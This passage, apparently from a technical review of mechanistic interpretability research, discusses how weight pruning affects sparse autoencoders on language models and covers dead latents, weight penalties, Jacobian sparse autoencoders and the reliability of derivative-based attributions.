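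$$v=cu+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,w,\qquad v'=cu+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,w'.$$

If $w$ and $w'$ are perpendicular to $u$ and to each other, the similarity between $v$ and $v'$ is $c^2$. It reaches the threshold of 0.7 when $c$ is about 0.84.

This would also explain why rare features match more often than frequent ones. TopK latents receive gradient only when they are active, so rare ones usually move less and would match more often even if pruning damaged all features equally.

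Other work makes this plausible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of an autoencoder's atoms were still close to their random starting directions after 10% of the training steps, when reconstruction had nearly levelled off. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders whose atoms had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. These explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.88 for automated descriptions of their latents, compared with 85% and 0.90 for unrestricted autoencoders. So an autoencoder can look successful even if its atoms stay close to where they started. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, while Borobia and colleagues had only 1.5 million, which they reused many times.

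Rare features appear to be less reproducible across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Features that reappeared under almost every seed were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that reappeared under almost none. This is the reverse of the pattern after pruning. The average feature reappeared about 75% of the time at the same similarity threshold. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that 30% of features were shared between seeds in a much larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B. Both figures are far above the 1% to 4% in the pruning study, which may mean that the pruning study's autoencoders were not trained for long enough.

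This doesn't prove that the rare features survived only because of the seed. Comparing the dense model's autoencoder from one seed with the pruned model's from another would largely settle the question, and Borobia and colleagues have already trained the autoencoders needed. Until someone makes that comparison, the advantage of rare features is weak evidence about pruning. The comparison of Wanda with magnitude pruning is more reliable, because the shared seed helped both methods.

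### Perturbation energy

Applying the dense model's autoencoder to the pruned model avoids the seed problem altogether, because there is only one dictionary. It also removes the need to train a second autoencoder. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) derives a bound on how much worse the original autoencoder can become.

Suppose a layer computes $h=Wx$, and pruning changes $W$ to $W+\Delta W$. The output becomes $h'=h+\delta$, with $\delta=\Delta W\,x$. Let $f(h)$ be the autoencoder's reconstruction of $h$, and assume that moving the input by some distance moves the reconstruction by at most $L$ times that distance. The new reconstruction error is

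$$h'-f(h')=\big[h-f(h)\big]+\delta-\big[f(h')-f(h)\big].$$

The first bracket is the old error, and the last has length at most $L\|\delta\|$. The error therefore grows by at most $(1+L)\|\delta\|$. Squaring and averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathbb E\|h'-f(h')\|^2\le\big(r+(1+L)\,\varepsilon\big)^2,$$

where $r^2$ is the mean squared error on the dense model and

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E\|\Delta W\,x\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top\big),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top].$$

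Gupte and colleagues call $\varepsilon^2$ the perturbation energy. Since $r$ and $L$ belong to the fixed autoencoder, $\varepsilon^2$ is the only part of the bound that depends on the pruning method. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how large the inputs are (on its diagonal) and how they vary together (off the diagonal). The three common pruning methods differ in how much of it they use:

- Magnitude pruning minimises the sum of the squared weights it removes, $\sum w_{ij}^2$. This equals $\varepsilon^2$ only if all inputs are equally large and uncorrelated.
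- Wanda minimises $\sum w_{ij}^2\,\mathbb E[x_j^2]$. It uses the diagonal of $\Sigma$ and ignores correlations.
- SparseGPT approximately minimises $\varepsilon^2$ itself. It also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for those it removes.

For example, take a unit with weights 0.5, 2 and 3. The first input has a typical (root-mean-square) size of 10. The other two have a typical size of 1 and are always equal. Suppose we must remove one weight. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.5, which gives $\varepsilon^2=0.25\times100=25$. Wanda's scores are 5, 2 and 3, so it removes the 2, which gives $\varepsilon^2=4$. A method that uses the full matrix can remove the 2 and raise the 3 to 5. Since the last two inputs are equal, the output doesn't change and $\varepsilon^2=0$.

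The bound's assumption about $L$ holds for a ReLU but not for the JumpReLU that the published Gemma 2 autoencoders use. A JumpReLU outputs zero up to a threshold and then jumps to the full value of its input, so a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the reconstruction, and no finite $L$ works. The derivation also covers only one layer whose inputs stay the same, but pruning a whole model changes the inputs of every layer after the first. Finally, the bound applies only to the total reconstruction error, which could stay small even if a latent stopped responding to the right inputs.

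### The old autoencoder on the pruned model

For this reason, Gupte and colleagues measured more than reconstruction. They removed half the weights from four models and ran SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, on each. Two of the tests silence latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession. Silencing the ten latents most closely linked to the cue should make the classifier use information about profession instead. In targeted probe perturbation, silencing the latents for one class should make that class harder to detect without affecting detection of the others.

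The table gives the percentage of the dense Gemma 2 2B model's score that was lost to pruning, calculated from the reported averages for early (0–8), middle (9–17) and late (18–25) layers.

| | Cue removal: early | middle | late | Targeted perturbation: early | middle | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 34% | 57% | 18% | 31% | 79% | 83% |
| Wanda | 13% | 21% | 4% | 30% | 28% | 24% |
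| SparseGPT | 22% | 31% | 7% | 27% | 39% | 20% |

Magnitude pruning did by far the most damage, as expected from the theory, but much of that damage did not show up in reconstruction scores. In the middle layers, explained variance fell only from 0.88 to 0.78, while the targeted perturbation score fell by four-fifths. Even Wanda, which barely reduced explained variance, lowered the targeted perturbation score by a quarter or more in most layers.

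The theory predicts the results less well for the other two methods, SparseGPT and Wanda. SparseGPT should come closest to the minimum of $\varepsilon^2$, and Gupte and colleagues describe it as the best at preserving the autoencoder. But in their averages for Gemma 2 2B, Wanda did better than SparseGPT on eight of nine measures. The results for the larger Gemma 2 9B were similar, but SparseGPT did better on most measures for the much smaller Pythia-70M. SparseGPT also left Gemma 2 2B better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 141 compared with 212 for Wanda, even though the old autoencoder worked less well on it.

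Gupte and colleagues identify the middle layers as the most fragile. This is true on average across methods and measures, and the cue-removal columns show it clearly. Under magnitude pruning, however, the late layers lost more explained variance than the middle layers (13% compared with 11%) and slightly more of the targeted-perturbation score.

The middle layers also had the lowest perturbation energy of their own, so the damage there can't come mainly from their own missing weights. Gupte and colleagues suggest it accumulates from earlier layers. They tried a schedule in which the share of weights removed starts at 20% at the start of the network, rises steadily to 60% by the middle, and stays there. At about the same average sparsity, perplexity fell from 212 to 148 for Wanda and from 141 to 98 for SparseGPT. They didn't report whether the autoencoder also worked better with this schedule.

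### Usable, but no clearer

With Wanda or SparseGPT, an existing autoencoder remains usable on a model that has lost half its weights, though it is less reliable for interventions. There is little sign that the features became clearer. A test for feature absorption checks whether a latent for a feature such as "starts with S" fails on certain words because another latent activates on them instead. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate of complete absorption improved slightly under Wanda, falling from 7.5% to 6.8%. But another absorption measure also improved slightly under magnitude pruning, which wrecked the interventions, so small gains on this test are weak evidence of clearer features.

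If pruning made features clearer, a new autoencoder trained on the pruned model might find them where the old one, trained on the dense model, couldn't. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared the two autoencoders on one layer of Gemma 2 2B after Wanda had removed half the weights. The new autoencoder explained 88% of the variance in the residual stream, compared with 87% for the old one. They also tested whether changing a few latents could alter one attribute, such as a city's country, without altering others. The new autoencoder did better on all three attributes of cities and worse on all three attributes of Nobel prize winners. They didn't retrain an autoencoder on the dense model in the same way, so some of these differences may come from the training rather than the pruning.

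There is little reason to expect this kind of pruning to make features clearer, because Wanda and SparseGPT are designed to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. If they did this perfectly, every activation would stay the same, and a polysemantic neuron would still respond to the same unrelated things. Frankle and Bau's networks could change more, because they were retrained with most of their weights missing, but the number of interpretable units didn't rise in those networks either.

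Pruning could still make the connections between features easier to follow, as it did in the final layers that Wong and colleagues refitted. The language-model studies didn't measure this, and at 50% sparsity a neuron in Gemma 2 2B would keep over 1,000 incoming weights.

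## Pruning the sparse autoencoder itself

The weights of a standard sparse autoencoder are dense. In one trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, each latent has 2,304 encoder weights and 2,304 decoder weights. Researchers have tried zeroing individual weights in a trained autoencoder, deleting whole latents, and penalising the weights during training. Deleting a latent removes its encoder row and decoder column, which shrinks the dictionary but leaves the other latents' weights as dense as before.

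### What a latent with few weights would mean

A latent's encoder row determines when it is active, and its decoder column (its atom) determines what it adds to the reconstruction. If the autoencoder works on the neurons of an MLP layer, the feed-forward part of a transformer block, an encoder row with four nonzero weights uses the activations of four neurons, and an atom with four nonzero weights adds to the reconstruction of four neurons.

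A sparse row is less meaningful in the residual stream, because the coordinates there are arbitrary in an ordinary transformer. We can rotate them and adjust the surrounding matrices without changing the function the model computes. The row would then generally no longer be sparse, as with the rotated gene data.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give an example of a latent made of a few neurons. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to imitate the input-output mapping of an MLP layer. One latent in their transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has its strongest activations on the word "red". Its atom is approximately

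$$0.68\,n_{5039}+0.38\,n_{7405}+0.15\,n_{10100}+0.09\,n_{4137},$$

where $n_i$ is the direction that neuron $i$ writes to the residual stream. Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent", and neuron 7405 responds to various colours. The combination is more specific than either. This is the double-sparsity model again, with the neurons' output directions as the base dictionary. The fit is only partial, since a cosine similarity of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the atom's squared length unexplained.

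If each row had only one nonzero weight, each latent would copy a single neuron, including its polysemanticity. Many transcoder latents already closely match one neuron. In the late layers of the models Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, these latents account for over half of all latent activations. They are active about a third as often as the neurons they match. This may make them easier to interpret than those neurons, because neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder latents, but neurons' weaker activations were harder.

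### Zeroing weights in a trained autoencoder

Gupte and colleagues (2025) pruned autoencoders as well as language models. They used versions of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B that had been pruned with Wanda to remove half of each model's weights. They then zeroed encoder and decoder weights in autoencoders that had been trained on the original models, apparently using Wanda for this step too.

For GPT-2, Gupte and colleagues tried sparsity levels from 25% to 99%. At up to 90% sparsity, reconstruction error rose only slightly for the MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the attention outputs, it stayed stable up to about 85%. Reconstruction remained good in some layers even at 99%. GPT-2 Small has 768 residual dimensions, so at 99% sparsity an average encoder row would keep about eight weights, few enough for a person to inspect. But they measured only reconstruction on GPT-2, so it is unknown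 whether the latents were still interpretable.

They ran a wider set of tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 25% or 50% of the autoencoder's weights removed. The table compares the pruned autoencoders with the original and with one newly trained on the pruned model. Attribute separation is the average score on the test with cities and Nobel prize winners.

| | Original | 25% pruned | 50% pruned | Newly trained |
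|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Residual stream** | | | | |
| Variance explained | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.883 |
| Active latents per token | 82 | 89 | 87 | 4,659 |
| Cue removal, 10 latents | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 0.047 |
| Attribute separation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| **MLP output** | | | | |
| Variance explained | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.539 | 0.750 |
| Active latents per token | 128 | 90 | 62 | 4,514 |
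| Cue removal, 10 latents | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Attribute separation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Gupte and colleagues conclude that pruning the old autoencoder works as well as training a new one, but the new one is barely sparse. It activates about twice as many latents per token as the residual stream has dimensions, which makes good reconstruction easy, and silencing ten of several thousand active latents should have little effect. This lack of sparsity also undermines the earlier comparison between the old and new autoencoders on the pruned model.

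The original autoencoder is a better baseline. Pruned autoencoders for the residual stream performed almost as well as the original with 25% of the weights removed, and slightly worse with 50% removed. Performance dropped more for the MLP output, where the cue-removal score fell by about half at 50% sparsity. The variance figures for the MLP output are less reliable, because the runs can't have used the same model on the same text. The language model's own loss was 5.06 in the run with the original autoencoder and 3.13 in the others.

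Cue removal and attribute separation test whether a few latents carry a concept that the researchers chose, which reconstruction doesn't measure. They don't test whether a person could say what a given latent responds to, and neither people nor a language model described or rated the latents. And at 50% sparsity, a typical encoder row for Gemma 2 2B would still have 1,152 nonzero weights.

Wanda may also spread the decoder's zeros very unevenly across latents. It removes the same share of weights from every row. Each encoder row belongs to one latent, so every latent loses the same share of its encoder weights. Each decoder row belongs to one output dimension and contains one weight from each latent, so some latents can lose more than others. If two latents are equally strong when active, but one is active on 0.1% of tokens and the other on 10%, the rarer one has a tenth of the root-mean-square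 activation. Its decoder weights must then be ten times larger to get the same Wanda score. Standard Wanda would therefore tend to erase the atoms of rare latents and leave those of common latents dense, which is closer to deleting latents than to simplifying each atom.

### Deleting latents

Pruning latents is often just cleanup. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) removes latents whose atoms have a norm below 0.99 or that activate less than once per million tokens, on the grounds that they are uninterpretable or too trivial to help.

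Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, went much further. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries together, so the first latents must reconstruct the input without the rest. The two authors scored each latent in the smallest dictionary by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the language model's loss along its decoder direction, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score. They then froze these latents' encoder directions, reset everything else, and trained again.

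After seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, using an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, 197 latents were in both of the last two selections. Autoencoders trained around this core scored better on several SAEBench metrics. The final autoencoders again had about 65,000 latents, most of them newly trained, so this doesn't show that 197 are enough. In the main version, the core was also exempt from the limit on active latents. The selection favours latents that affect the model's predictions, whether or not people can understand them.

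### Dead latents

Training alone can also leave latents unused. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, interpret this as a collapse of interpretability. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (here ten) and rebuilds the image from them. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents to 4,096 of that network's internal activations.

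They made only the activations sparse and pruned no weights, so despite the title, the results are not evidence about weight-sparse networks. In one version, they used TopK and lowered the number of active latents from 500 to 50 over 50 passes through the data. In the other, they increased an L1 penalty on the activations a hundredfold.

The images came from dSprites, which has simple white shapes that vary in five factors, such as shape and position, and Shapes3D, which has coloured scenes that vary in six. Roy and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was active on fewer than 0.1% of the test images, and as specialised if its activation shared more than 0.5 units of mutual information with one of the factors.

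| Images and method | Dead latents | Specialised latents |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, TopK | 34.4% | 1,188 |
| dSprites, L1 | 41.7% | 479 |
| Shapes3D, TopK | 62.7% | 328 |
| Shapes3D, L1 | 90.6% | 86 |

They attribute the higher L1 rates to greater sparsity, 99.5% or more compared with 90% for TopK. But the 90% appears to be the reduction from 500 active latents to 50. Having 50 active latents out of 8,192 is 99.4% sparsity, so the two methods ended up about equally sparse.

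Dead latents do not by themselves mean that interpretability was lost. The images in dSprites have 113 factor values (3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions in each direction), and those in Shapes3D have 57. If a dictionary of 8,192 latents used exactly one latent for each value, it would be very easy to interpret, yet about 99% of its latents would be dead.

The threshold can also misclassify latents as dead when they respond to very few images. A latent that responded to a shape at only one of the 1,024 positions in dSprites would be active on 0.098% of the images and count as dead. Such misclassification probably isn't the main explanation for the dead rates, since halving the threshold lowered them by only about one percentage point. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same problem under strong sparsity, where latents classified as dead still fired occasionally.

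The number of specialised latents is closer to a measure of meaning than the number of dead ones, and it doesn't track that number. When Roy and colleagues trained the TopK versions for another 100 passes, the number of specialised latents on dSprites fell by 54%, while the share of dead latents stayed at about 35%. On Shapes3D, the number of specialised latents rose by 82%, while the dead share fell by only 3 points. Before that extra training, sparsification had reduced the specialised latents on Shapes3D from 905 to 328, which is better evidence of a loss than the dead latents are. For dSprites, the paper lists 1,188 specialised latents at $k=50$ in one table and at $k=500$ in another, so the size of any decline is unclear.

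Roy and colleagues also find it paradoxical that the Mutual Information Gap, which measures how cleanly each factor maps to one number in a representation, remains stable. But they describe the metric as a measure of the variational autoencoder's ten numbers, which can stay well organised even if the attached dictionary deteriorates.

### Why latents die

Evidence suggests that latent death depends heavily on the training recipe, which conflicts with the claim that it is intrinsic to sparsification. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), an autoencoder with 9,216 latents for Gemini text embeddings had 29% dead latents with 64 active at a time and 4% with 256, so the sparser code did have more dead latents. But adding a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error reduced the 29% to 0.4%, with 64 latents still active at a time.

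The starting point matters too. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split a latent's input before training into

$$w\cdot x=w\cdot\mu+w\cdot(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation vector. The first term is the same for every input. If it is very negative, no input can make the latent active, so the latent is dead from the start. Let $\gamma$ be the length of $\mu$ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 inputs, the predicted share of latents that a ReLU keeps permanently at zero is

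$$P=\Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution (not the base dictionary). At $\gamma=1$, this is about 1 in 100,000. At $\gamma=15$, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, it is 39%.

TopK makes the problem worse because it selects the same few latents with large positive shifts every time. When it selects 64 of 8,192 latents, the corresponding formula gives 98% dead latents at $\gamma=15$. Simon and colleagues observed 98% dead latents in AlphaFold3 before training, and subtracting the average activation reduced this to under 5%.

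Some of the latents in Roy and colleagues' paper may have died because its encoder formula doesn't subtract the average. Their method also reset inactive latents only when more than half were dead, and the final dSprites runs with TopK didn't reach that level. They acknowledge that their rates changed when they improved the revival methods.

Dead latents can still accompany worse features. On the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that subtracting the average gave more monosemantic latents and recovered more biological concepts than an uncentred dictionary four times as large. The dead latents there came from a poor starting point, and fixing it improved the live latents.

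### Penalising the weights during training

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L1 or L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights. On MNIST digits, they compared runs with different random seeds and counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions matched between runs. When atoms had unit length and the encoder and decoder started with matching directions, 1.7% of live features were shared without a penalty, 14.1% with L1 and 22.5% with L2.

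When atoms have length 1, lowering their L1 norm raises Hoyer's sparseness score, so the L1 runs come close to training an autoencoder that is sparse in both weights and activations. But Jedryszek and Crook don't report how many weights became exactly zero, and their more detailed tests, on the language model Pythia-70M, used L2, which doesn't tend to produce zeros.

There, the L2 penalty mostly killed latents. With 40 active per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained alive. Although the penalty applies to individual weights, it can remove whole latents. A latent that TopK rarely selects gets little gradient from reconstruction, while the penalty keeps shrinking its encoder weights, which makes it even less likely to be selected.

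The surviving latents were more reproducible. About 35% were shared across seeds, compared with under 2% without the penalty. To test steering, Jedryszek and Crook added a latent's atom to the residual stream and asked a language model whether the generated text had moved towards the latent's described concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. However, the test excluded 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised autoencoder because they had no valid description, and it excluded none from the unpenalised one. Counting the excluded latents as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%.

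Automated description scores were about the same for the latents with valid descriptions. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an unpenalised dictionary of that size for comparison.

### Building latents from a few neurons

A literature search found no sparse autoencoder or transcoder trained with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights per latent. In the closest transcoder experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski added a training term that pulls each latent's encoder and decoder towards a weighted sum of its four nearest neurons. The weights stay dense in residual coordinates and become only approximately sparse in neuron coordinates.

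They started this transcoder's latents at neuron directions, so the fairest comparison is with one that started the same way but had no extra term. Adding the term raised unexplained variance only from 20.9% to 21.3%. They then gave a language model groups of contexts in which the same neuron was active, one group per latent, and asked it to assign a new context to the right group. It was correct 92.7% of the time with the extra term and 91.8% without it. The difference is within the margin of error, so tying latents to a few neurons didn't make their meanings measurably easier to tell apart. An ordinary transcoder scored 93.7%.

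Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) got more encouraging results with matrix factorisation. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* factorises MLP activations into neuron combinations and non-negative coefficients, keeping only the largest few entries in each combination. The resulting features beat published sparse autoencoders at steering GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and did about as well at detecting concepts. The sparse combinations also showed how features were related. For example, the combinations for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons and differed in a few others. But the method differs from a sparse autoencoder in other ways, so the steering result doesn't isolate the effect of sparse weights.

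Connections can be sparse even when activations are not. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a model's weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices and treats each coordinate between them as a unit. When this method and transcoders preserved the model's loss equally well, circuits built from these units generally needed fewer active connections than circuits built from transcoders. However, the method doesn't force most units to be inactive on a given input, and the units in a smaller circuit may still lack a clear meaning.

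Even a latent built from four neurons could affect thousands of latents in a later layer. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) penalises those connections directly.

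## Training two sparse autoencoders with sparse connections between them

An MLP layer turns a dense vector $x$ into a dense vector $y=f(x)$. To find out what the layer computes, one could train a sparse autoencoder on $x$ and another on $y$, then look at which input latents affect each output latent. With ordinary autoencoders, an output latent tends to depend slightly on many input latents, because training doesn't discourage this. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Lucy Farnik and colleagues train the two autoencoders together and penalise these dependencies, without changing the language model's weights.

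### The penalty on derivatives

Let $s_x$ be the code for the MLP's input and $s_y$ the code for its output. The map from one to the other is

$$s_y=f_s(s_x),\qquad f_s=e_y\circ f\circ d_x\circ\tau_k .$$

Reading from the right, $\tau_k$ is TopK, $d_x$ is the decoder that turns the input code back into an MLP input, $f$ is the original MLP, and $e_y$ is the encoder of the output autoencoder, which ends in a TopK of its own. The derivative

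$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}$$

measures how much output latent $i$ responds to a small change in input latent $j$. The matrix of all these derivatives is the Jacobian, and the full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| .$$

The codes need no L1 term because TopK already makes them sparse. With $\lambda=0$, minimizing the loss is the same as training two ordinary TopK autoencoders independently. The atoms again have length 1, so training can't lower the penalty by rescaling the latents.

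As with virtual weights, 32,000 latents on each side give about a billion possible connections, but with $k=32$ only 1,024 of them join active latents on any one token. All other entries of $J$ are exactly zero. An output latent that TopK didn't select stays at zero when an input changes slightly, so its row is zero. The $\tau_k$ at the start of $f_s$ makes the columns of unselected input latents zero too. That is its only purpose, since the code already has at most $k$ nonzero entries and $\tau_k$ leaves it unchanged.

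The chain rule gives the remaining $k\times k$ block as

$$J_{\text{active}}=W^{(y)}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(u)\big)\,W_1\,W^{(x)}_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

keeping only the encoder rows and atoms of the active latents. Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weight matrices, $u$ holds the inputs to its hidden neurons, and $\phi'$ is the slope of their activation function. This is the earlier formula for virtual weights with an MLP in the middle. The slopes depend on the input, so $J_{ij}$ changes from token to token, whereas a virtual weight is fixed.

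Training changes only the two autoencoders. It can remove a connection only by making an encoder row perpendicular to the direction the MLP maps an input atom to. That direction varies between tokens, so the derivatives of active pairs become small but rarely exactly zero.

The penalty takes little compute because the block takes only three matrix multiplications and a few elementwise operations. On Pythia-70m, the smallest model used, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary autoencoder. Farnik and colleagues had to train the output autoencoder on the MLP's real output, $f(x)$, instead of on $f(\hat x)$, because the reconstructions $\hat x$ are meaningless early in training and using them made training unstable.

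### Sparser Jacobians at little cost

The main experiments used layer 15 of Pythia-410m, an open language model, with $k=32$ and 300 million training tokens. Measured over 10 million tokens, the Jacobian SAEs had far fewer derivatives above small thresholds such as 0.01 than ordinary SAEs. At $\lambda=0.5$, the model's loss with reconstructed activations was only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. For Pythia-70m, the best $\lambda$ was about 1. Reconstruction and model loss got worse above that value, almost entirely because of the output autoencoder, and Farnik and colleagues do not explain why.

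Counting the Jacobian entries above a threshold can overstate sparsity, because an L1 penalty also shrinks the entries it keeps. For example, derivatives of 0.2, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 all exceed a threshold of 0.01, but if each is divided by 3, only the first does, even though their relative sizes are unchanged. To check for this, Farnik and colleagues compared several norms of the Jacobian on Pythia-70m. Uniform shrinkage would lower all the norms by the same proportion. The L1 and L2 norms fell much more than norms that depend on the few largest entries, so most of the effect was a real increase in sparsity.

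The latents of Jacobian SAEs were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs, so any gain in interpretability would be in the connections. The two kinds of SAE had very similar "fuzzing" scores across the odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410m. Fuzzing scores a latent's description automatically by having a grading model judge whether highlighted tokens activate the latent.

Individual connections gave less conclusive results. One of the strongest in Pythia-410m links an input latent and an output latent that both activate on words like "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". Its derivative reached 0.40, compared with a magnitude of about 0.002 for an average pair. Both latents are easy to describe, but from the link we learn mostly that information about a contraction goes in and comes out. Farnik and colleagues found such pairs generally interpretable but left interpreting them properly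 to later work.

Farnik (2025), in the post *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, agreed with a commenter who wanted a clear win on some interpretability metric or a compelling example. Nobody tested whether the sparser connections help people understand an MLP.

### Trained and random transformers

Two flexible autoencoders might find sparse connections in almost any function, even one that computes nothing of interest. A randomly initialised transformer is a useful control because it has learned nothing.

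Fuzzing scores do badly on this control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In the smallest models, the random copies scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed with size, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the results overlapped. Yet latents in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The similar scores of Jacobian and ordinary SAEs therefore suggest that the penalty didn't make latents harder to describe, but they don't show that either set consists of features the model learned.

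Jacobian sparsity did distinguish trained models from random ones. Farnik and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers who reported the fuzzing result, found that with both kinds of autoencoder, Jacobians were sparser in the trained transformer than in the random one. The penalty also made a larger relative difference in the trained transformer. They conclude that sparse computation is at least partly learned.

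A commenter on Farnik's post pointed out that this measure has the same threshold problem. If training only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant, every derivative would shrink, fewer would exceed the threshold, and the computation would look sparser. The commenter suggested a measure that ignores scale, such as the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms, which Hoyer's sparseness score uses. Farnik replied that the L2 norm depends too heavily on the many small entries, and preferred to normalise by the L4 norm or the largest entry. She agreed that this comparison needed more data. The check on several norms compared Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones, so it doesn't resolve the problem for trained and random models.

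Even a measure that ignores overall scale would depend on the choice of coordinates. If we stretch the model's activations along the direction of one output feature and retrain the autoencoders, that feature's latent takes larger values and its derivatives with respect to the input latents all grow, although the model's computation is essentially unchanged. The random-transformer result is encouraging, but without a better measure it is weak evidence that training makes computation sparse.

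### How far to trust a derivative

A derivative describes the effect of a small change to a latent, but people who interpret a network usually want to know the effect of removing the latent altogether. The derivative predicts both if the output is a linear function of the latent. Farnik and colleagues tested for linearity by varying one input latent, keeping the others fixed, and measuring one output latent. Of 10,000 such functions, 88% were linear over the latents' normal range, 10% were flat up to a threshold and linear after it, and 2% had another shape. They also subtracted 1 from input latents, whose median value is 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs of input and output latents in Pythia-410m, the size of the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent.

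The 2.3% error rate is per pair, and each input latent belongs to 32 pairs on any token, so changing one input latent produces about 0.7 wrong predictions on average. These errors can be large. In a typical error, the derivative is near zero, but the output latent drops to zero because it falls below the cutoff for selection. The test also covered only output latents that were already active, so it missed any that would have become active.

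In ordinary TopK autoencoders, most of the change comes from latents entering or leaving the selection. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) silenced single latents in one layer of a Pythia model and recorded the latents one layer later. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. In those cases, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change on average. On one Pythia-70M pair, predictions from derivatives had a median error of 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1.

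The derivatives were more accurate than this suggests. When Li used them to update every latent's score and then applied TopK again, the error fell to 0.121. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, which have no such jumps, derivatives alone gave an error of 0.075. Much of the error therefore comes from TopK, which Jacobian SAEs use because it keeps the block of derivatives the same size on every token.

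Some of the jumps may also matter little to the language model. Li wrote both sets of predicted latents back into Pythia-70M and compared their effects on subject–verb agreement with that of the real intervention. The average error was 0.285 for the predictions that allowed for jumps and 0.146 for those that ignored them. When latents swap in and out, the reconstruction changes by more than the model's activations do, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's autoencoders were not trained with a Jacobian penalty and spanned whole transformer blocks. Jacobian SAEs might do better, since the penalty made more of the functions linear, but nobody has run this test on them.

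Small derivatives can also add up. Suppose an output latent has one derivative of 0.2 and 31 of 0.009, and every input latent is at 2.5. The large one contributes 0.5. The others all fall below a threshold of 0.01, but together they contribute about 0.7 if they have the same sign. Someone who looks only at the large connection would then miss more than half of the total contribution to the latent.

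Finally, a connection's strength on one token is only a limited guide to its strength on others. In Pythia-410m, the derivative for a given pair of latents varied between tokens with an average standard deviation of 0.0009, a little under half the size of the average derivative. The rarity of most pairs is a bigger problem. Of the pairs that were active together at least once in 10,000 web documents, half were active together six times or fewer. Researchers can list the strong connections for a single token, but a description that holds for all inputs would rely on very few observations of most pairs.

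### The difference from transcoders

A transcoder is also meant to explain an MLP, but it has a sparse hidden layer between a dense input $x$ and a dense output $y$. Jacobian SAEs use sparse descriptions of $x$ and $y$ and keep the original MLP between them.

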